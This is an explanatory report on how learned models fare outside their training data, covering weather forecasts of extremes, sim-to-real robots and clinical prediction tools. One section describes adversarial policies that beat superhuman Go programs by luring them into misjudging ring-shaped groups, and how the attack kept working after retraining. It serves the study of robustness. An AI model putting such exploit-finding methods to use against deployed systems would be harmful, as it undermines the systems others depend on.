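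In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds rose by 85 miles per hour in a day. Nearly all the forecasts from the models trained with strong storms reached Category 5, though about a day late. Every forecast from the model trained without them had Lee weakening at first and then recovering slowly to a moderate Category 3, and a forecaster would have had no sign that this was wrong.

The usual scores did not reveal the problem either. The model trained without strong storms did about as well as the others on global weather, weaker cyclones and cyclone tracks. Tracks depend mostly on large-scale winds, which are not rare. However, *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that the learned model Pangu-Weather beat physics-based models on typhoon tracks overall but did worse on rare sudden turns.

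### Storms from elsewhere

More encouragingly, a model trained without strong Atlantic storms could still forecast them to some degree, because its training included strong Pacific ones. A model trained without strong Pacific storms could likewise forecast those to some degree, and on 3 of the 13 Western Pacific test storms it did about as well as the model trained on everything.

However, what a model learns from one kind of storm carries over to another only if the two work alike. The training set without strong tropical cyclones still contained winter storms at higher latitudes with pressures below 988 hectopascals, but these didn't help the model forecast strong tropical cyclones. Temperature contrasts between air masses drive winter storms, while heat from condensing water drives tropical cyclones, so wind and pressure are related differently in the two.

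In April 2024, a storm dropped about 60 mm of rain in 12 hours around Dubai, nearly twice the local maximum of 33 mm in the training data of two learned weather models, GraphCast and AIFS. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, found that both models forecast more than 50 mm five days ahead. ECMWF's physics-based model also forecast the event well.

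This looks like extrapolation from Dubai's own weaker rain, but the models could also have learned from equally heavy rain that the same kind of storm brought elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere during the training years. The researchers call this "translocation". To test for it, they trained GraphCast further on altered data in which no similar storm outside Dubai brought more than 30 mm, leaving Dubai's own record unchanged. If GraphCast had been extrapolating from local rain, the change should have made no difference, but its forecast for Dubai fell to slightly above 30 mm. It still got the winds and pressure patterns right.

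Models can also forecast poorly within the range of their training data. In December 2023, a similar storm brought Florida about 90 mm of rain in 12 hours. GraphCast forecast close to 60 mm five days ahead, even though its training data included such storms with up to 126 mm. Sun and colleagues attribute part of this underestimate to smoothing, since neural networks learn broad patterns more readily than small, sharp ones. A third model, FuXi, forecast too little rain for Dubai five days ahead but 44 mm one day ahead, which also suggests that the event's rarity was only part of the problem.

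### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

In 2026, researchers began to actively dispute whether learned models fail on record-breaking weather in general. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, April 2026) compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. The comparison covered every case in 2018 and 2020 in which temperature or wind at a location broke its 1979–2017 record for that month. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, though one heatwave can produce many of them at neighbouring points.

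Most of the learned models were better than the physics-based forecast over all weather, but the physics-based forecast was better for record heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time. The learned models forecast too few records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to how far the event exceeded the old record, as if the forecasts had a soft cap near the most extreme value in training. The falling-ball averaging model has a similar but hard cap. Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that physical equations still apply in unprecedented weather, whereas a purely data-driven model essentially interpolates between past weather patterns.

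In October, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) objected in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that the comparison was between two different kinds of forecast. The learned models in it each issue a single forecast and are trained to minimise squared error, which pushes that forecast towards the average of the possible outcomes. The physics-based forecast is one simulated future, which may predict an extreme or miss it.

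Suppose the local record is 38 °C and tomorrow has a 40% chance of 40 °C and a 60% chance of 35 °C. The average is 37 °C. If the temperature reaches 40 °C, a perfect forecast of the average is three degrees too low and misses the record. Even a perfect forecast of the average would therefore have larger errors on more extreme days. *Beyond the record* (2026) makes the same point about judging forecasts only on days that turned out extreme. Zhang and colleagues had partly addressed this by also selecting cases by the forecast instead of the outcome, and the physics-based model still did better. That deals with the choice of days, but the comparison is still between an average and a single simulation.

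Wessel and colleagues therefore tested newer learned models that issue a range of forecasts, as weather services do. They compared Google's WeatherNext 2 and the diffusion-based WeatherGen with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble of 50 forecasts for heat in 2022. Depending on the lead time, 39–45% of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for WeatherGen. A standard statistical correction lowered the physics-based figure to 9–16%, but the learned models' probabilities were still clearly more accurate.

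The result depends on which data the forecasts are checked against. ERA5 and ECMWF's operational estimates of the weather often differ on which temperatures were records, and the learned models' advantage was inconsistent when checked against ERA5. The learned models again beat the physics-based ensemble when checked against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, though by a smaller margin. At those stations, 50–52% of records were above all their forecasts, compared with 62–63% for the ensemble.

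So the claim that learned models always do worse on records is too strong, at least for heat. Zhang and colleagues had expected the newer kind of model to have the same trouble because it has the same training data, but for heat in 2022 it did no worse than physics-based forecasts. Wessel and colleagues claim no more than that, since their study covers one year and one variable and doesn't rule out limits on extrapolation. A local record is also a weaker test than a storm deleted from the training data. London's temperature on 19 July 2022 was a record there, but many hotter places reach it every summer.

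Cyclones remain harder to forecast. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested the newer models on 178 storms. FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, located the storm better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that could be scored. But its peak winds were too weak, and the ensemble's were closer to the reference.

Better data can correct much of this. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind model trained on global weather data and an expert-compiled archive of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones. The archive supplies the peak winds that the global data are too coarse to show. In 2023 and 2024 the model's average five-day track error was 230 km, against 370 km for ECMWF's ensemble, and it forecast wind strength more accurately than a specialised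 US hurricane model. The gain came from adding strong storms to the training data, so it doesn't show that the model would handle a storm outside the range of those in the archive.

### How Go programs lost

A game-playing system, unlike a weather forecasting model, can face an opponent who looks for its weaknesses. KataGo, a freely available Go program, plays far better than any human. Its neural network estimates who is winning and suggests moves, and a search looks ahead through possible continuations. KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself.

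Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings by provoking a particular blunder rather than by playing Go well. The same attack worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts could learn it and win consistently without a computer's help.

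In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling all the empty points next to it. The attacker lets KataGo build a large group that closes into a ring around some of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo keeps treating the ring as safe until it's too late to save it.

Self-play probably helps to explain the blind spot. Both players in a practice game share the same habits, so if neither tends to attack a ring, the network rarely loses a game because it misjudged one. One hypothesis is that the network misjudges rings because it learned a way of counting a group's empty neighbouring points that works for ordinary chains of stones but fails when a chain closes on itself. As with the low pressure in a tropical storm, the individual features are familiar and only their combination is new.

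KataGo's developer then added such positions to the program's training. Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, adapted an earlier attacker, which won 65% of games against a version from December 2023. After the developer added positions from that attack too, the researchers adapted the attacker again, and it won 56% of games against a version from May 2024 that examined about 65,000 positions per move. The new ring was larger and more oblong. The defences seem to have narrowed the range of attacks that work, but they had not removed the weakness. Ordinary opponents don't aim for such rings, so KataGo would seldom lose to them because of it.

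### When does a learned rule extrapolate?

The falling-ball formula extrapolated because its form was right and because the same physics holds at four seconds as at two. Either condition can fail. Air resistance hardly affects a steel ball in its first seconds but eventually stops it from speeding up, so the formula fails on a long enough fall.

Neural networks have no such formula built in, and a good score doesn't show that they have learned one. In a tropical cyclone, wind speed and the pressure gradient keep a known balance. Sun and colleagues found that this balance broke down within about 200 km of the centre in FourCastNet's forecasts, even in the copies trained on every storm, which still forecast strong storms fairly well. However, earlier work that Sun and colleagues cite found that learned models respond realistically to small disturbances unlike any in training, and Chalumeau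 and colleagues found that newer models link wind and pressure much as the reference data do, although their winds are too weak.

Knowing the exact rules isn't always enough either. KataGo's search applies the rules of Go correctly in any position, but it can examine only a small part of the possible continuations. It relies on its network's learned estimates for the rest, and the errors come from those estimates.

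Whether a model is interpolating or extrapolating also depends on how it represents its cases. If each of 5,000 unrelated measurements has a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking its record today, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or over 99%. If one record-breaking measurement is enough to put a world weather map outside the training range, nearly every map is outside it, and models forecast most of them well. One speculation in the Dubai study is that a model may represent similar storms in different places in nearly the same way internally, in which case the Dubai forecast was interpolation.

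Developers often widen the range of the training data instead of relying on extrapolation, as with the cyclone archive and the extra Go positions. Where no real examples exist, they can try to make some. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) made small changes to the starting conditions of 2022's Hurricane Fiona in a weather model. The altered storm turned west like Hurricane Sandy in 2012, with a central pressure more than 20 hectopascals lower than Sandy's. Hakim and Agrawal list training data among the possible uses. Sun and colleagues also favour synthetic storms from physics-based models, but warn that researchers still have to work out how to place them in realistic global weather without causing unphysical forecasts.

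## Does skill learned in simulation or in a laboratory carry over to real places?

Robotics relies on synthetic data even more than weather forecasting does. A weather model can learn from decades of records, but no such archive exists for a robot hand turning a cube or a drone flying through a gate. Engineers often train a robot in a simulator, a program that calculates how the robot and the objects around it would move, and then load the trained weights into the real machine. Because a simulator never matches the world exactly, moving from simulation to the real machine is a distribution shift.

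### What a simulator gets wrong

Reinforcement learning involves a huge number of bad attempts, which do little harm in a simulator. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI trained a five-fingered hand in a simulator. The simulated hand earned 5 points for each goal it reached, such as turning one face of the cube, and lost 20 points if it dropped the cube. It practised for the equivalent of about 13,000 years. With a real hand, somebody would have had to pick up the cube after every drop, and the tendons would have worn out.

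When the researchers sent the same commands to the real and the simulated hand, the joints moved visibly differently. In the real fingers, the near segment bends before the far one, while the simulator bent both by about the same amount. They corrected that error, but others are harder to remove. Real motors have some slack and respond after a delay, sensors give noisy readings, and friction varies. A real Rubik's cube also has a little give, which lets one face turn while its neighbour is slightly out of line, and the amount of give differs between brands.

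Relying on cameras adds to the gap between simulation and reality. The hand needed a second network, trained entirely on computer-generated images, to estimate the cube's position from three camera images. When the training images didn't vary in lighting, colour or camera angle, the network misjudged the cube's orientation by 4 degrees on simulated images and 129 degrees on real ones. Varying them raised the error on simulated images slightly, to 6.5 degrees, but reduced the error on real images to 7.8 degrees.

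### Making reality one more variation

This remedy is called *domain randomisation*. Engineers vary the simulator's settings widely instead of trying to make it exact. The real world should then fall somewhere inside the range, so that the system can interpolate rather than extrapolate. A robot hand that has practised with slippery and sticky cubes, short and long delays, and light and heavy objects can handle the real cube as one more variation.

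Choosing the ranges by hand takes a lot of trial and error, so OpenAI automated the choice. Suppose friction is one of the settings and its measured value on the real hand is 1.0. Training begins in a single simulated world where friction is always 1.0. From time to time, the program sets friction to one end of its current range, draws the other settings at random from theirs, and records how well the hand does. After enough of these trials, it averages the results. If the average is above an upper threshold, the program widens the range, say to 1.0–1.1. If the average is below a lower threshold, it narrows the range. It adjusts both ends of every setting's range in this way. In the remaining trials, the hand practises in worlds drawn at random from the current ranges, so the worlds get more varied only as the hand gets better.

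Akkaya and colleagues tested this on a simpler task, turning a block to one requested position after another. An attempt ended when the hand dropped the block, ran out of time or reached 50 positions in a row. The table shows the average number of positions reached, over 500 attempts in the simulator and 10 on the real hand.

| Ranges used in training | Simulator | Real hand |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by hand | 42.5 | 2.7 |
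| Automatic, small | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| Automatic, medium | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| Automatic, large | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic, very large | 45.0 | 16.0 |
| Automatic, largest | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The version with hand-chosen ranges and the "large" automatic version trained for the same time, nearly 14 days, and scored about the same in the simulator. On the real hand, the automatic version reached five times as many positions. As with the 50 copies of ResNet-50, similar scores on the familiar test did not mean similar performance elsewhere. The two best versions also had more training, so their results can't be attributed to wider ranges alone. With ten attempts, the averages are also quite uncertain (the average of 32 has a standard error of 6.4).

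Wide ranges may also help the network that controls the hand learn to adapt during an attempt. The network has a short-term memory of the current attempt. Akkaya and colleagues suggest that it can't memorise a separate solution for each of countless simulated worlds, so it learns to adjust to whichever world it is in. Its weights stay fixed in deployment, but its behaviour can still change as it handles the real cube.

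Learning was much slower when the researchers randomised the simulation over wide ranges from the start than when they widened the ranges gradually. Engineers can also vary only the effects they have thought of. OpenAI tried to cover the rest by using randomly generated neural networks to disturb the simulated physics, but these disturbances may not resemble what the simulator leaves out.

The real hand also worked in a tightly controlled setting, a cage with fixed cameras and a motion-capture system that tracked its fingertips. In most experiments, the cube contained sensors that reported how far each face had turned. An ordinary program chose the moves, so the trained network only had to carry them out. Even with this help, the hand solved the cube in 60% of attempts from easier scrambles and 20% of attempts from the hardest.

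Changes to the laboratory equipment could greatly reduce a controller's skill. The researchers reran a trained controller from their earlier block-turning project, with the same weights, after they modified the hand and the cage. Its average fell from 18.8 positions to 4.0.

### A drone that beat champions on one track

Engineers can also measure the gap between simulator and reality and correct for it, which suits a robot that will work in only one place. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes doing this for Swift, a racing drone that steers itself using only its own camera, motion sensors and computer. Swift's controller first trained for 50 minutes on one workstation, in a simulator flying 100 drones at once. The researchers then flew a real drone around the track for about 50 seconds while a motion-capture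 system recorded its exact position. They used these flights to model the errors in the drone's estimate of where it was and in the simulator's prediction of how it would move. They added these errors to the simulator and trained the controller a little longer.

That small amount of real data mattered. In simulated tests with realistic aerodynamics or noisy position estimates, Swift finished in every condition, while none of three rival methods, including one that used domain randomisation, finished a lap. Kaufmann and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favoured Swift, since its rivals hadn't had the real data. The rivals did better with a model of the position errors, but only Swift completed the track reliably.

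According to the University of Zurich's *Drone race*, Swift raced three human champions in June 2022 in a hangar at Dübendorf Airport, near Zurich. Each race was three laps of a 75-metre track with seven gates, and the champions each had a week to practise on it. Swift won 5 of 9 races against Alex Vanover, 4 of 7 against Thomas Bitmatta and 6 of 9 against Marvin Schaepper. Its fastest race was half a second quicker than the best human time.

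Swift won 15 of 25 races, which shows that it could compete with the champions but is weak evidence that it was better. If two pilots were equally good, a given one of them would win at least 15 of 25 races about one time in five. The contest was also uneven in some respects. Swift reacted in about 40 milliseconds, compared with 220 for expert pilots, and it could sense its own acceleration, whereas the pilots had only video. But the pilots' cameras delivered four times as many images per second.

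Swift lost four races by hitting its opponent, four by hitting a gate and two by being slower. It had no information about the other drone and always flew for the fastest expected time, while a human pilot with a comfortable lead can slow down to avoid a crash. Swift wasn't trained to recover from a crash, although the human pilots could often keep flying after one. Its vision system also relied on the track looking as it had in training, so a change in the lighting could make it fail.

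Swift's skill was therefore closely tied to one track. It had a map of the gates, and the real flights used to correct the simulator took place there. The contest was fair, since the pilots had practised there too, but the races don't show how Swift would do on a new track without new measurements.

### From camera images to movements

A household robot would need to work in kitchens its engineers have never measured. In *π0.5* (2025), its announcement of a general-purpose model, the robotics company Physical Intelligence says the biggest challenge in robotics is doing even a simple task correctly in a new setting or with new objects, rather than agility or dexterity.

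π0.5 is a *vision-language-action model*. Such models usually start as vision-language models, which learn from web images and text to describe pictures and answer questions about them. Developers then train them on recordings of robots performing tasks, adjusting the weights so that the model's movements match those in the recordings. The hope is that general knowledge, such as what a drying rack looks like, will carry over from the web data to the robot's work.

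*π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that controls a wheeled robot with two arms. The model receives images from four cameras, joint positions from sensors, and an instruction from a person, such as "clean the bedroom". It first writes out a smaller task, such as "pick up the pillow". A separate, smaller part of the network then refines random numbers in ten steps into the robot's next 50 commands, enough for about a second of movement. Each command sets 18 or 19 values for the arms, grippers, torso and wheels. The cycle then repeats with new images. No other software plans the path or checks for collisions.

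The company collected about 400 hours of data from robots like this one doing chores in about 100 homes, but 97.6% of the examples in the first stage of training came from other sources. These included arms fixed to tables, robots in laboratories, and captioned pictures from the web.

### Physical Intelligence's own tests

The company tested π0.5 in three real homes that were not in its training data, with ten trials per task. The robot put dishes in a sink, an object in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket, and each task usually took two to five minutes. Black and colleagues report that it succeeded consistently in each home. The robot had already practised these chores, so the trials tested it on new rooms and objects rather than new kinds of work.

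To find out how much the variety of homes mattered, the researchers trained versions on mobile-robot data from between 3 and 104 locations, keeping the number of distinct examples the same. They tested these versions in mock rooms. Performance generally rose with the number of locations, and the version with 104 did about as well as one trained on data from the test rooms. Versions without the broader training did much worse, whether they learned only from the 104 locations or only from the test rooms.

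Leaving out the data from other robots made the robot worse at the chores. Leaving out the web data made no clear difference to the chores overall, but the robot then followed instructions less well when they named kinds of objects missing from its robot training, such as a funnel or safety goggles. So the variety of the training data mattered here as well, and some of that variety could come from sources quite unlike a robot in a kitchen.

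Black and colleagues report several failures. The robot still had trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles, some cabinets were physically hard for it to open, and its arm could block its view of the spill it was supposed to wipe. Sometimes it opened and closed the same drawer several times while putting things away.

The tests award partial credit, with one point for picking up each of four dishes and another for getting it into the sink. A robot that picks up all four but gets only two into the sink therefore scores 75%. Ten trials are also too few to measure high reliability. A robot that fails one time in five has about an 11% chance of succeeding ten times in a row.

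In November 2025, Physical Intelligence announced π\*0.6, a successor to π0.5 that uses reinforcement learning on real-world tasks to raise its success rate and speed. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, the next model, π0.7, folded T-shirts on a two-armed industrial robot with an 80% success rate, although the company had collected no folding data on that robot. The company says that experienced human operators do about as well when they first try the same task by remote control. These are the company's own figures, on tasks it chose.

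### A test by outsiders

In *EBench*, Gao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested four vision-language-action models, including π0.5 and its predecessor π0, on the same 26 simulated tasks. The group works at Shanghai AI Laboratory and several universities, not at Physical Intelligence, which developed the two π models. It trained all four models further on the same 6,600 demonstrations and counted a success only when a model finished the whole task. The table shows success rates in percent on cases similar to the training demonstrations and on a test set with unseen backgrounds, objects and wordings.

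| Model | Cases like the training | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
| π0 | 41.3 | 34.4 |
| InternVLA-A1 | 33.1 | 27.6 |
| XVLA | 28.3 | 24.7 |

When only the background or the wording of the instruction was new, the models succeeded in 29–42% of attempts. When background, object and wording all changed together, success fell to 19–38%, and π0.5 still did best. Each model did worse in new conditions, but the larger problem was that even the best one failed more than half the time on cases like those it had practised. The drop was fairly small partly because the training demonstrations already varied in background, objects and wording, much as in domain randomisation.

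Success rates varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. On tasks that required accuracy to within a centimetre, the best model succeeded 21.7% of the time and the other three 5–11%. All four failed every attempt at two of the 26 tasks. π0.5 received 57% of the available partial credit but completed only 41% of the tasks, so a partial-credit score can make a robot look considerably more reliable than it is.

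Pretraining helped. The pretrained π0.5 scored 41.0% on EBench, while a copy that started from random weights and learned only from the EBench demonstrations scored 15.9%. But the score depends at least as much on the benchmark. On LIBERO, an older set of simulated tabletop tasks, the pretrained π0.5 scores about 97%.

EBench runs entirely in simulation, and Gao and colleagues don't claim that its scores predict how the models would do on real robots. They see it as a way to screen models before physical tests. It is therefore more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often π0.5 would succeed in somebody's kitchen. Physical Intelligence's own trials are more realistic, but there are far fewer of them.

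### How often would a person have to step in?

A laundry that bought a folding robot would care less about its success rate than about how often someone had to help. If the robot handled 160 shirts in a shift with an 80% success rate, it would misfold about 32 of them. To leave only one for a worker to redo, it would have to succeed more than 99% of the time, and the worker would still have to find that shirt.

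Longer jobs are even harder because each step is another chance to fail. If cleaning a kitchen takes ten steps and the robot gets each one right 95% of the time, it will complete all ten without a mistake only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.6). A robot that notices a dropped plate and picks it up can finish more often, so the ability to recover may matter as much as the accuracy of each movement. The simulated hand's training attempts ended when it dropped the cube, and Swift's ended when it crashed, so neither had practised recovering from those mistakes.

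Robots are easier to make reliable when their job is narrower. Black and colleagues note that robots limited to a few basic actions, such as picking up objects, can already work in homes that are entirely new to them if their designers build in assumptions about the task. However, these robots can't do much else.

Experiments can also undercount the help a robot needs. In the π0.5 evaluations, the researchers excluded trials they cancelled because the robot broke down, time ran out or something else went wrong. That is reasonable when comparing training methods, but in a laundry somebody would have to deal with the robot each time.

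## Do medical programs keep their accuracy in new clinics, and can any act without a doctor?

A medical program's mistakes can be harder to notice than a robot's. If a hospital program gives a very sick patient a low risk score, the patient's later decline can look like an ordinary turn for the worse. People can find out how well such a program works only by comparing its output with what happened to many patients, and hospitals often start using programs without doing this.

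### A sepsis alert outside its developer's tests

Sepsis is a severe reaction to an infection in which organs begin to fail. Doctors often can't be sure at the time whether a patient has it. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) cite research that links each hour's delay in treatment with a 4% rise in deaths.

In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells software to more than half of US hospitals and health systems, released a model to warn staff early of sepsis. Every 15 minutes, the model calculates a risk score for each patient from their electronic record. Epic had developed and checked it on 405,000 patient encounters (visits or stays), according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

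Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation of the two groups gives 1.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) compared the scores with the outcomes of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019 and found an AUC of 0.63. The counts in the table use the hospital's alert cut-off, which was within the range Epic suggested.

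| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Patient had sepsis | 843 | 1,709 |
| Patient did not | 6,128 | 29,775 |

Sensitivity, the share of sick people a test flags, was 33%. Specificity, the share of healthy people it clears, was 83%. Only 12% of the alerts were for patients who had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one case. The alerts also added little to what doctors already knew, since only 183 were for patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

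### Why the two figures differed

Part of the gap comes from Epic's labels, because training examples define what a model learns to do. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic counted patients as having sepsis if the hospital had billed for it, although billing practices differ between departments and hospitals. Epic also dated the start of sepsis from when a doctor intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, objected that the resulting model predicts the sepsis that doctors recognise, at the time they recognise it, and that doctors are known to miss cases.

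Suppose a nurse worries about a patient at noon and a doctor orders blood tests. The orders appear in the record, and the model's score rises at 12:15. At one o'clock the doctor prescribes antibiotics. If that is recorded as the start of the illness, the model counts as having predicted it 45 minutes early, even though the nurse and doctor suspected it before the score rose.

Something like this seems to have happened. In a later study, the model was no better than a coin toss when it used only data from before patients received treatment or tests, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions* (2024). HealthITAnalytics puts its accuracy at about 53% on data from before a doctor ordered a blood culture. The researchers suspect that the model relies on signs in the record that doctors already suspected sepsis.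 That would be a shortcut much like that of the X-ray program that recognised which hospital took the scan.

Much of the drop from Epic's figures therefore probably comes from how Epic defined success rather than from Michigan's patients, and a stricter test at the hospitals that supplied the training data might have found it too. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides had defined sepsis differently.

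The Epic sepsis model also did worse at hospitals where sepsis was more common, according to a study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals, described in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Across outside tests, its AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* pooled results for five Epic models, including the sepsis model, and found lower and much more variable scores than Epic had reported.

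A poor AUC doesn't rule out a benefit, though. MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, ran a randomised trial of an alert based on Epic's model in its emergency department. It reported that flagged patients got antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital when their doctors could see the alert. An alert that is often wrong may still speed up treatment in a busy department if staff respond to it.

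### Epic's new model

Epic released a new model in 2022. It consists of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the trees before it, and a hospital can train it further on its own past patients. Epic also replaced billing codes with Sepsis-3, an international definition that requires a suspected infection and signs of organ damage. Epic said in a statement that this definition didn't exist when it developed its first model (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, Becker's Hospital Review).

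In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 encounters at four US health systems that had switched to the new model. The old model kept running in the background without triggering alerts, so they could compare the two on the same patients. The old model's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and the new one's from 0.82 to 0.92. To make the sites comparable, they set each site's alert cut-off so that the new model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

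| Health system | AUC | Cut-off score that catches 60% | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases left out because no early blood count was available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory (Atlanta) | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The cut-offs are perhaps the most useful figures for a hospital manager. A score of 14 at Michigan was equivalent to a score of 37 at Emory, so Michigan would have missed many more cases if it had used Emory's cut-off. Michigan and Oregon are large referral centres where patients stay longer and sepsis more often begins after they arrive, which makes it harder to predict.

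Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the last column excludes patients who already met the definition of sepsis by then. At Michigan, these patients were 30% of all sepsis cases, so catching 60% of the rest means catching about 42% of all cases.

The new model roughly doubled the share of flagged patients who had sepsis, but a hospital that wants warning of sepsis within the next 12 hours would still have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each real case. All four health systems had trained the model on their own patients, so the results don't show how it would perform straight from the vendor. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether it saves lives.

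The labels still depend on doctors. Under Sepsis-3 as the researchers applied it, an infection counts as suspected only if doctors ordered a culture and gave antibiotics, so the labels miss untreated sepsis. An alert could also prompt a doctor to do both, which would make the alert look correct. This effect is unlikely to be large, because the rate of sepsis at the four systems stayed about the same after the switch.

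Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by hiding the scores from staff. They ran the new model on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts. Under three standard definitions of sepsis, the same scores gave AUCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94, and the number of cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832. Under Sepsis-3, excluding scores recorded after doctors ordered cultures or antibiotics did not change the AUC. Excluding scores recorded after the first order for a lactic acid test, which doctors often request when they suspect sepsis, reduced it from 0.89 to 0.75. The new model does much better than chance before doctors act, but some of its accuracy seems to depend on doctors already suspecting sepsis.

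Epic says that health systems with 731 hospitals were using the new model in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

### An eye test that no doctor reads

Hospitals can tolerate a sepsis alert that is usually wrong because a nurse or doctor decides how to respond. Software that screens for diabetic eye disease may give patients a result that no doctor has checked.

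Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, affects about 30% of people with diabetes and is a leading cause of preventable blindness among working-age adults, according to a 2026 review in Retinal Physician. Patients may not notice it until it is advanced, so health authorities recommend regular eye checks, but fewer than two-thirds of US adults with diabetes get them regularly.

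In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first medical device that may give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image. A trained assistant in an ordinary doctor's office photographs the back of each eye, and the software checks whether the photos are clear enough. If it detects more than mild retinopathy, the patient should see an eye specialist; otherwise, the patient should be retested in a year. The software covers only this disease, so a negative result is no evidence that the patient is free of, say, glaucoma. The manufacturer, Digital Diagnostics, now sells it as LumineticsCore, and the FDA has since cleared two competitors, EyeArt and Aeye-DS.

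The authorisation was based on a trial of 900 primary care patients. IDx-DR flagged 87.2% of the patients who had more than mild retinopathy and cleared 90.7% of those who didn't.

If 1,000 people take the test and 100 of them have more than mild retinopathy, then at these rates the software flags 87 of the 100 and about 84 of the other 900. About half of the 171 people it sends to a specialist therefore don't need to go. Of the 829 people it clears, 13, or 1.6%, have the disease.

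A specialist examines everyone with a positive result, so a false alarm causes an extra trip and some worry before a doctor corrects it. Nobody examines people with a negative result until the next screening, so the software's autonomy matters mostly when it clears people. A developer who wants the test to be safe without a doctor will therefore usually accept more false alarms to reduce misses. The trial is less informative about advanced disease, because a primary care sample of this size would typically contain little of it, according to *Retinal Physician*.

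Without the software, patients often get no eye examination at all. The same review describes a randomised trial among young people with diabetes in which everyone offered the automated test on the spot completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of those whom doctors referred to a specialist in the usual way. This is a strong argument for letting the software work without a doctor in places where people skip appointments, but a much weaker one where a national service already reaches most patients.

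### Eight programs on the same photographs

Manufacturers test their programs on different patients, so their published figures are hard to compare. Researchers ran seven programs on the same 311,604 images from 23,724 US veterans, and sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86%, according to *Retinal Physician*. Most of the programs were no better than human graders. One found only 74% of cases of proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced stage, in which fragile new blood vessels grow.

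The largest such test comes from the National Health Service (NHS) in England, which invites people with diabetes for regular eye photographs. Up to three trained people grade each set. In *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*, Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues (2025) invited 25 manufacturers to submit programs, and eight did. The researchers ran all eight programs on 1.2 million images from some 200,000 screening visits in north-east London, an area with large White, Black and south Asian populations. The manufacturers had not trained their programs on these images and could not see the human grades.

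The table shows the percentage of visits that each program flagged. The first column covers patients whose final human grade called for referral, and the second covers patients with no visible disease.

| Program | Disease needing referral | No visible disease | All visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 98.7 | 61.4 | 73.5 |
| EyeArt | 98.2 | 26.4 | 48.5 |
| Eyecheckup AI | 95.8 | 50.6 | 64.9 |
| OphtAI | 89.8 | 13.2 | 34.1 |
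| DRISTi | 87.2 | 38.9 | 49.8 |
| Remidio | 87.0 | 8.6 | 28.3 |
| MONA | 84.2 | 4.3 | 22.8 |
| Retmarker | 83.7 | 18.2 | 32.7 |

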